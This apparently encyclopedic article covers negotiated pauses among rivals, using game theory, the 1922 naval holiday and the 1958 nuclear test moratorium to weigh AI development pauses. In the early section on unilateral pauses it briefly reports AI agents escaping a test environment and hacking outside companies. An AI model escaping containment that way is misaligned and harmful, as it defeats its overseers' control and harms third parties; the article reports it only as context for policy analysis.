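# Negotiated pauses and standstills among competing technology developers

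## What a negotiated standstill is and why rivals find it hard to keep

In a negotiated standstill, rivals stop a defined activity at its present level for a time, each on the condition that the others do the same. The rivals can be states, companies or laboratories, and the activity can be anything from building battleships to training larger AI models. Some standstills rest on a signed treaty, and others on little more than matching public declarations. The parties have often called them "freezes" or "moratoriums" instead. A pause is the strict version, in which some line of development stops completely for a time. Pacing is a looser version that means slowing down without stopping, and AI companies began using the word in mid-2026.

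Rivals have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, according to the political scientist Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, which makes such agreements only a little more common than wars between states. The theory came much later. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as resting on "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies". They wanted it to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came, and cut the cost of preparing for it.

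In the late 1950s, Americans mostly treated disarmament and military policy as separate, if not opposed, subjects, and anyone who spoke of interests shared with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism, as the political scientist Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Schelling and Halperin's argument therefore sounded bolder then than it does now. They held that the superpowers had common interests in military policy itself, exactly where everyone expected the conflict to be sharpest. On this view, a standstill requires an outcome that both sides prefer to the race they are in, but it does not require friendship or trust.

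Three other things resemble a negotiated standstill. The first is a developer stopping alone. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI paused its model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Its competitors had promised nothing in return. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though one side may still take a step alone in the hope that the other will copy it, so a lone pause can be a first step toward a negotiated one.

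A government rule also differs in that it binds companies whether or not they agree, but only within the country's borders. In a model of two competing countries, the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that some domestic rules lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole, because the foreign follower keeps racing and catches up at a dangerous stage.

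A permanent ban has no planned restart. Nobody expects members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, to resume weapons work after an agreed interval. Some proposals fall between a permanent ban and a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), but only "until there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for building it.

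### Why each side races anyway

Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing the same powerful technology. Each must choose whether to pause or advance without seeing the other's choice. Gan gives the four possible outcomes the values below, based on assumptions about survival, strategic control, catastrophe risk and cost. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order.

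| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A does better by advancing in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess B's intentions. B faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so both advance and each gets 1.0, which is 1.5 less than if both had paused.

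This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player's payoffs rank in this order, from best to worst: exploiting a cooperative rival, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited.

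A has two separate motives to advance. If B pauses, A gains 0.7 by advancing, and if B advances, A avoids losing 0.4 by advancing too. Reassurance that B will pause addresses only the second motive, so A would still want to advance even if it were certain that B would keep its word. Signing a treaty does not by itself change any of the payoffs in the table.

Rivals can also easily overlook the best joint outcome. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked through what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, in which case Britain would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The author recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

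A standstill is easier to keep if the two countries will face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In the table, a country that cheats gains 0.7 once, then forgoes 1.5 in every later round that its rival refuses to pause. But the threat works only if later rounds still matter. Any standstill is at risk of a breakout, in which one party resumes the stopped activity, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage before the others can respond. If one breakout can settle the contest, the threat of future punishment does little to deter it.

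### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Some researchers dispute that the table describes AI. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that no state would want to run it alone. The race would then be a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all help to trap the stag but go after rabbits if they suspect that someone else will. In such a game, a state that expects its rival to pause wants to pause too. It would race only out of fear that its rival will, not out of greed, so an agreement has to give each state confidence that the other will pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), make a similar argument and also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma.

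The incentives could also be worse than in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Game theorists call this Deadlock. On those payoffs, the players have no reason to negotiate a standstill, because both earn more per round by racing. Joint caution earns more over the whole game only when the risk that a player can build up by racing exceeds about 13 percent.

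So the choice of game turns largely on how bad, and how likely, the players think disaster is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this explicit. Each of two states either pauses or races; racing makes a win likelier but carries a 15 percent chance of losing control of the resulting system. Their key variable is the cost of that loss, measured against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Take two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all contest and little technical uncertainty. Their formulas then give two thresholds:

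- Below a cost of about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The middle band is the stag hunt, and the prisoner's dilemma lies within the lowest band. If one state is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The model has only two players, who each choose once, and nobody knows the true cost. Its results also depend on what governments believe, and two governments may believe different things. A treaty drafter who cannot tell which band the other side is in is safer planning for the prisoner's dilemma, since terms strong enough to hold there should also reassure a rival that was only afraid.

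### What an agreement has to settle

Jervis lists the ways to make cooperation more likely, which correspond to entries in the table: make pausing together more valuable, reduce the gain from exploiting the other side, reduce the harm from being exploited, make a mutual race worse for both sides, or strengthen each side's expectation that the other will comply. An agreement does these things through five terms.

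A negotiated standstill must first define what stops. An AI agreement might forbid any training run above a set amount of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The definition is harder to write when the technology has peaceful uses that nobody wants to give up, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, treat as a basic dilemma of arms control. If the definition is too narrow, the parties can keep racing in related work it doesn't cover, but if it is too broad, they lose things they value and the pause is worth less to them.

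Verification lets each side learn whether the other is complying. Inspectors might, for example, visit a declared data center and count its chips. A country that expects to be caught violating the standstill can no longer count on the 3.2 in the table.

Under a reciprocal standstill, each side's restraint depends on the other's. If one navy starts building a forbidden ship, the other may start one too. This condition protects the parties from one another but not from a capable developer that never joined. If such an outsider gets close enough to them, the parties may have to choose between the agreement and their lead.

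Supply rights are what a party may still make, buy or receive during the standstill. A country that shuts down a reactor, for instance, may get fuel oil to replace the lost electricity. Such terms make pausing more valuable and ease worries about supply. Jervis points out that countries that are not self-sufficient try to control resources beyond their borders, because no international authority can guarantee that supplies will keep coming. A promised supply partly substitutes for that control as long as the supplier keeps delivering.

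The last terms are duration and exit. The parties might agree to stop for ten years, with either free to leave on six months' notice. An exit clause limits how long a country can remain stuck with the 0.6, and governments sign more readily when they are not locked in. They also know that they cannot bind their own successors or the other side's.

All five terms depend on the response window, which is the time a compliant party has to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive. Jervis observed that states which can survive being cheated "can more easily trust others", because they can wait to see what a rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. A country with a year to respond can accept fairly loose inspection, whereas for one with two weeks, even the fastest inspection may be too slow.

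### Inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the fear of cheating explains too little about why standstills fail. A government that wanted to prove its compliance could open its sites to inspectors, who would catch any violation at once if given enough access. An explanation must therefore also account for why governments so often refuse that access.

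Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can undermine arms agreements by revealing too much. An official checking a military base for banned missiles also learns the layout of the base, the condition of the other weapons and perhaps how best to attack it. In their model, one state may arm and a rival may monitor it. The monitoring must reveal enough that secret arming would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use its new advantage to attack, or arm, than keep the deal. If detecting secret arming requires revealing more than that, no agreement exists that both would keep, even though both would be better off with one.

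In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, however fast a cheater could arm and however slowly the other side could respond. Perfect monitoring would leave the victim of cheating no worse off than with no deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the war of 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between verification and security in great-power bargaining between the world wars and throughout the Cold War, so it is not limited to dictators facing a hostile superpower. American officials discussed it openly.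 In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect on "our own security".

The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what is inspected and what is nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without broad access to military sites. Turning the resulting material into a bomb is a small job that could happen at any of many bases, so checking for it would expose far more. A country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities also has less to lose from inspections than one where the army runs everything.

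Katzke and Futerman are somewhat optimistic about applying this to AI. They expect inspection of AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, but they think the largest training projects stand out, especially if governments keep those data centers separate from those running military systems. That depends on whether frontier developers, the companies or state programs building the most capable models of their time, still need enormous, visible sites. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheaper or more widely distributed training would make inspection harder.

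### Doing without force

A state that cannot get a rival's consent might try a physical blockade, which means stopping the rival's development by force or by physical control of what it needs. For example, it might bomb a reactor or cut off every source of advanced chips. Coe and Vaynman group invasion, limited strikes and sanctions with matching the rival's arms, as costly things a state does when it has no deal.

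Imposing limits by force can work against a weak or defeated country, and some arms control has consisted of little else. Vaynman counts the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, as an arms control agreement. Between near-equals, the risk is usually too great. Katzke and Futerman expect that a nuclear power which saw a rival nearing superintelligence might consider a limited attack on its data centers or chip factories, gambling that the war would stay limited. Few governments would want an arrangement meant to reduce danger to depend on that gamble. Companies have even fewer options because they cannot lawfully raid a competitor.

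No court or police force above states can enforce the agreement either. If one party cheats, a compliant party can normally only withhold the promised supplies, expose the violation, or resume racing. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the injured party would be better off racing than waiting, as in the table, where racing yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6, and would discover the violation while it can still compete.

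## The battleship building holiday, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their navies. Its central term was a ten-year halt in battleship building, with a few exceptions, which they later extended to the end of 1936. People called the halt a "naval holiday", a phrase that was already ten years old. Britain had offered Germany such a holiday before the First World War, and Germany had turned it down.

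### Churchill's offers to Germany

Britain and Germany were then racing to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battle cruisers. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 of them and Germany 17, according to the naval historian Maurer (2014). In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two extra ships for every one that Germany added to its program. He then offered to drop five British ships if Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913. He wanted each government to match the other's restraint without a treaty or negotiation. He repeated the offer twice in 1913, this time proposing that Britain drop four ships if Germany dropped two, which he estimated would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

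Kaiser Wilhelm replied that a holiday "would only be possible between allies". His government first wanted a political understanding with Britain that improved Germany's strategic position. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary, had made rivaling Britain at sea his life's work, and a holiday would have left Britain ahead. He also worried that the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases and had become the largest party in the German parliament, might use the offer against him. A halt could also put shipyard workers out of a job, and many in Berlin suspected a trick. Maurer notes that even a refusal was useful to Churchill, who could point to it when fellow Liberals complained about naval spending.

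So Germany's leaders did not prefer a joint halt over continuing the race. That is closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance about British intentions would have changed that preference. In May 1914 Churchill drew up an agenda for talks with Tirpitz that added limits on ship size and mutual inspections, but the foreign secretary and prime minister would not let him go, and war began that summer.

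### Hughes's opening offer

After the war, the naval race restarted among the winners. By the autumn of 1921 the United States had 15 capital ships under construction, some barely begun and others as much as 86 percent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in Goldstein and Maurer's collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japan was working toward eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain planned four very large ships and intended to keep up with both countries.

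None of the three could comfortably afford this. Congress cared more about lower taxes and the national debt than about battleships, and President Warren Harding's administration doubted that Congress would pay even to finish the ships already under construction. Britain owed the United States a huge war debt, and its prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that naval spending would stifle the economic recovery. Japan was in recession, and its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had told legislators in 1919 that the country was "simply not up to" competing with the United States.

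Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. He reminded the delegates that the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on armaments, then proposed specific ships to scrap. Under the plan, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the United States would give up all 15 of its unfinished ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would abandon its four new ships and scrap older ones. Japan would give up seven new ships, some not yet begun, abandon plans for eight more and scrap ten old ones. The Spectator (1921) put the total at 66 ships.

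Hughes based the size of each fleet on its existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. This gave the United States and Britain equal fleets and Japan one 60 percent as large. It also let the delegates avoid a potentially endless argument about how large a navy each country needed.

The Americans had also planned for a refusal. A month earlier Harding had told a friendly journalist that if the others wanted a race, they would get one. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the offer. But a refusal would have put the blame on them and made it easier to get money from Congress.

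### What Japan got for a smaller fleet

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength because its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's, which was not quite enough. At 60 percent, it would be 67 percent stronger. The historian Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer that Japanese officers therefore believed the ten points between the two ratios would decide whether they won or lost.

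Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, thought that avoiding war with the United States mattered more than any ratio, and that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few extra ships. He accepted 60 percent in return for a standstill on Pacific fortifications. Article XIX of the treaty (ibiblio, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications in listed Pacific territories, or expanding the repair facilities already there. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, as well as Japan's Formosa (now Taiwan) and several Japanese island chains. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay just west of the boundary.

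This was a good trade because the Americans and British gave up so little, as neither government wanted to pay for large fortified bases in the western Pacific anyway. Without such bases, a fleet attacking Japan would have nowhere nearby to refuel and repair, which made up for much of Japan's ten-point shortfall in the fleet ratio. Maurer, in his own chapter of the collection, concludes that Japan was left dominant in the western Pacific.

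The Americans were also secretly reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, through a code-breaking office in New York run by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State Department and the army. The U.S. Army says the office deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. According to NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), some translations arrived late and only confirmed press reports, but others exposed disagreements in Tokyo and helped the negotiators push Japan to the least it would accept. The telegrams probably do more to explain why Japan settled for 60 percent than why it signed at all. According to Asada, Kato decided almost as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept the plan.

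### The battleship Mutsu and the French objection

The Japanese battleship *Mutsu* nearly upset the arrangement. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan had hurried to complete it, partly with money from public collections, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), and refused to give it up. The conference let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap an older ship instead. To restore the balance, it allowed the United States to finish two more battleships and Britain to build two new ones, with each country scrapping older ships in exchange.

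The British admirals were delighted because they had wanted new ships that used the lessons of the war. The episode also showed that any standstill based on existing strength has a weakness, because it gives everyone a reason to rush nearly finished projects to completion before the cutoff.

France wanted as many capital ships as Japan and resented equality with Italy, but it had no large building program to bargain with. It accepted a small battle fleet on condition that nobody limited the number of smaller warships, so Hughes had to drop his proposed ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This spared the British, who had secret instructions to protect their freedom to build cruisers, from having to object.

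### The terms of the treaty

The treaty came into force in August 1923. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than eight inches. The figures below are from the treaty's text. Those for the French and Italian fleets of 1922 are in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than the tons used for the other figures.

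| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Eventual limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Under the final limits, the last two figures are closer to 1.67, because 175,000 tons is a third of 525,000. The 1.75 fits the round 500,000 tons in Hughes's original plan. The limits were targets to be reached over time, and Britain and the United States would not reach full equality until 1942, as replacements gradually evened out the fleets.

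None of the five powers could lay down a new capital ship before 12 November 1931, except for the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement when the old ship was 17. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Cruisers and other smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but there was no limit on their number. The five powers also promised not to build oversized warships for other countries or transfer their own warships to foreign navies, so that surplus ships could not go to countries outside the treaty.

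The rules were meant to make scrapping hard to reverse. Within six months after the treaty took effect, each navy had to strip its condemned ships of guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either engines or side armor. Within 18 months it had to sink them, break them up or convert one for target practice. As a generous exception, a navy could turn two of them into aircraft carriers, and the United States made the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* out of unfinished battle cruisers.

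The treaty had no penalties, so the main deterrent to cheating was that the other signatories would build too. That threat was credible because battleships took so long to build. The replacement rules allowed about three years between starting work on a new ship and retiring the old one, and a country had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty. A compliant navy would therefore have had years to respond to a breakout, provided that it noticed and had kept its shipyards working. Britain's First Sea Lord, Admiral David Beatty, worried about the shipyards, since idle yards lose their skilled workers.

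### Checking ships without inspectors

The powers agreed to tell one another which ships they meant to replace, when they authorized and started building new ones, and the tonnage and main dimensions of each. No inspectors verified these reports. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose, because attachés and journalists could observe a battleship's construction and launch without learning much about anything else.

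The system worked best for counting ships, because any naval attaché would have noticed a missing or extra cruiser. In February 1936, for instance, the British told an American admiral which cruisers they planned to scrap or convert to meet the 339,000-ton limit set by a later treaty, according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Limits on a ship's weight were hard to verify. The negotiators used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve boiler water, so that navies needing fuel for long voyages would not be at a disadvantage. But the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in that condition, and that nobody could reliably work out the figure by looking at a ship in harbor. Japan announced its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they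 displaced more than 11,000 after it had strengthened them. The blog describes them as probably the worst violation of the tonnage limits.

Buckley blames the lack of verification for violations large and small, but he dates most of the serious ones to the 1930s, when the political agreement was already failing. Some disputes were honest, such as the British complaint that American improvements to old battleships went beyond the modernization that the treaty permitted. The evidence suggests that navies misstated the figures on individual ships but did not build secret battleships during the holiday. An extra thousand tons of armor and machinery could help a ship in battle, but it was too little to offset a five-to-three disadvantage between fleets.

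### Where the competition went

The navies turned to smaller warships, which they could still build, and treated the limit of 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns as a target. Britain and Japan soon had large programs of cruisers built close to that limit. In 1931 London's *Daily Telegraph*, in a report preserved in Papers Past's *Royal Navy Cruisers*, dismissed this kind of ship as a hybrid "born of political expediency" that the navy had tried and found inadequate.

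Japan also put money into large, fast submarines. Its planners still planned to fight the American fleet in the western Pacific but had too few battleships, so they added a first stage to the war plan, in which submarines would wear the fleet down as it crossed the ocean. The political theorist Hedley Bull later argued that the treaty had similarly encouraged aircraft carriers, which eventually made the battleship obsolete.

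This shift used up some of the savings. American naval spending stayed at about $350 million a year through the 1920s, and Buckley cites a suggestion by the historian William Braisted that the money not spent on battleships went to carriers and naval aviation. Maurer argues that the cruiser competition was still much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced. The battleships and battle cruisers that the three navies had planned would have been far larger than the ships that had caused alarm before 1914.

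In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to try to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect their trade, which would have come to more than twice the tonnage the Americans had in mind (Naval Gazing, 2019). They proposed to keep the cost down by splitting cruisers into a heavy class and a light class of 7,500 tons with six-inch guns. The Americans had come to reduce fleets and refused a limit that would mean more ships. The conference failed, and Coolidge asked Congress for 15 heavy cruisers.

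The quarrel was partly about geography. A battle fleet exists mainly to fight another battle fleet, so setting a ratio between fleets makes some sense. But an empire with trade routes all over the world needs cruisers in many places at once, however many its rival has. The two governments could agree on equality only in the class of ship that both used for the same purpose.

### The London treaties and the escalator clause

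The naval powers did better in London in 1930, where all five agreed not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). This extended the holiday just as it was about to end. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to scrap nine more capital ships between them and accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received more than 60 percent in these smaller classes.

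France and Italy refused to join the new limits. Britain had to keep up with both in European waters, so it insisted on an escalator clause. If French or Italian building threatened one of the three parties to the limits, that party could exceed its limit by enough to meet the threat, and the other two could then increase their fleets in proportion.

The clause let a party respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, and the proportional increases preserved the ratio among the three parties. Its weakness was that one outsider could lead all three to build, even a party on the other side of the world that it didn't threaten. Buckley thought the clause opened the way to almost unlimited building. The parties used the treaty's flexibility more modestly in 1936. The correspondence in the Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom* concerns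 keeping existing ships beyond the limits, under the escalator clause and a related article.

By then Japan was moving toward withdrawal. Kato Tomosaburo had died in 1923. His fiercest opponent at Washington, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, had wept when Japan accepted 60 percent and had spoken of revenge. He later built a following among younger officers who found the ratio humiliating. Japan's prime minister had to overrule the naval staff to sign the London treaty. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, and the politicians who favored cooperation lost influence. Japan gave its two years' notice under the Washington treaty in 1934. One country's notice ended the treaty for all, so the limits expired on 31 December 1936.

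The other powers tried to preserve some limits at a second London conference. Britain offered to drop the ratios and limit only the size of ships, while the Americans refused to let Japan's share grow. Japan would not sign. The United States, Britain and France kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and agreed to exchange building information under the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), which had another escape clause in case a country outside the treaty built larger ships. Japan then began building the much larger *Yamato*-class battleships. In March 1938 the three signatories opened talks on a higher limit, and the Americans wanted at least 45,000 tons, according to the Navy General Board. The three agreed on that figure the same year.

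### Whether the treaty made a difference

Some analysts think the treaty only formalized what would have happened anyway. Bruce Berkowitz argued that voters and legislatures would not have paid for the battleships, so the treaty, the most celebrated of arms control agreements, may have been irrelevant. Colin Gray drew the more general conclusion that arms control works only when nobody really needs it. Maurer challenges both arguments in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer.

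His best evidence is that Britain had already tried restraint without an agreement. At the end of the war it canceled three large ships, hoping that the Americans would slow down in response, but they kept building. By the winter of 1920 to 1921 Lloyd George's government had reluctantly decided to resume building, despite the cost, unless it could get a deal. Every government wanted a halt because budgets were tight, but none could conclude from this that the others would stop.

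The deal could also have been much weaker. British and American naval leaders expected the United States to finish its program under any agreement, and Britain to add eight to twelve ships. Delay would have made a weaker deal more likely, because the United States could have completed three more battleships within 18 months, and Japan expected to finish two in 1922. Japan had fought hard to keep the nearly complete *Mutsu*, so governments would have been very unlikely to scrap several finished ships.

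Berkowitz is probably right that Congress would have canceled some of the American ships, and Buckley shares his doubts about funding. But it's hard for this alone to explain why there were no new American or Japanese battleships for more than a decade, and why dozens of existing ones were destroyed. Maurer makes the stronger case on the narrower question of whether the treaty stopped a building race.

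It is much less clear that the treaty kept the peace. Maurer himself thinks war between Britain and the United States was unlikely, given their open political systems. Peace with Japan depended on more than ship numbers. At Washington, the powers also replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which the Americans disliked, with a promise among four powers to consult one another, and nine countries signed a treaty on trade with China. Buckley believes the naval agreement depended on these political ones, and that later conferences failed because the Americans became obsessed with ratios and neglected the political agreements. Gray's rule fits the 1930s well enough, since the limits could not restrain Japan once its government wanted to expand.

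Goldstein and Maurer argue that the naval limits were one reason Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly in the 1930s. Maurer thinks the two governments should have treated Japan's departure from the treaty system as a warning and started to outbuild Japan, instead of trying to preserve the system.

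## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced that they would stop testing nuclear weapons, and all three stopped in the autumn of 1958. The halt lasted almost three years, until 1 September 1961. Unlike the naval powers, which had signed a treaty with a tonnage table, the three governments never signed a document setting out their obligations to one another.

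Fallout from nuclear tests made the halt popular. The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, and one of the crew died. President Dwight Eisenhower also thought that a moratorium would improve his country's image. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. But a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised in April 1958 that continued testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead, which implied that the United States had more to gain from a standstill than the Soviet Union did.

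### Stopping by announcement

The Soviet Union moved first, declaring on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a very large test series nine days earlier, and the Americans were weeks away from starting their own. Eisenhower, in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), called the timing "peculiar". He went ahead with the American series and proposed that scientists first study whether anyone could detect a violation.

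The scientists reported in August that detection was feasible, within limits. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested. After that he would renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date but criticized the time limit and the conditions.

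The moratorium was announced ten weeks in advance, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all used the time to test as much as they could. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic until the end of October, while the United States had to stop its own series before finishing it. Japan had rushed to complete the battleship *Mutsu* before the 1921 Washington Naval Conference for much the same reason.

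The Soviet Union then missed the deadline and continued testing at another site for several days. On 7 November Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer. But he kept the American halt in place "for the time being", and the Soviet tests stopped. A formal treaty might have collapsed over such a clear violation in its first week. Because the moratorium rested only on declarations, Eisenhower could overlook the violation, but any of the three countries could also easily leave later.

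### The Conference of Experts

The scientists had met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 as the Conference of Experts. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal a blast in the atmosphere, and underwater microphones could pick up even a small one in the ocean from 10,000 kilometers away.

A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so distant observers can detect it only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, an American shot called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

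The proposed method would distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes rock toward some stations and pulls it away from others, where the ground should first drop. The method required a clear signal from the same event at five or more well-placed stations.

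The Western delegation calculated that a network would need about 650 stations to identify most one-kiloton events. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, plus existing earthquake observatories. The Western experts objected that an observatory's staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

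The two sides compromised by raising the target to five kilotons and adopting a British design with 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more. The network was supposed to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton blast. That left 20 to 100 suspicious events a year worldwide. Inspectors would have to visit those sites, look for fresh tunnels or mine shafts, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

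*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by Herbert Scoville of the CIA, describes how much the Soviet side conceded at the conference. It accepted foreign observers on air-sampling flights, staffed control posts on its territory and, in principle, inspections. It also pressed for a more sensitive network than the West wanted, which would be odd if it planned to cheat. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union "would openly abrogate such an agreement before risking being caught in a violation". Three years later it came close to doing this when it openly resumed testing. The experts at the conference did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger one, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

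### Counting earthquakes

When the American negotiators returned in January 1959, they reported that seismic records from their underground tests of the previous October suggested the Geneva network would reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

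The true number for the Soviet Union and China was about zero, as seismologists had established by the early 1970s. Romney overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what the network could detect. He also misjudged how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Seismologists measure magnitude (*m*), whereas the negotiators cared about yield in kilotons (*Y*), and the formula connecting them depends on the local rock. Richards and Zavales give three versions, using logarithms to base 10:

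| | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **American estimate around 1960** | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | about 19 kilotons |
| **Nevada test site, measured later** | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kilotons |
| **Main Soviet site, measured later** | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | about 2.5 kilotons |

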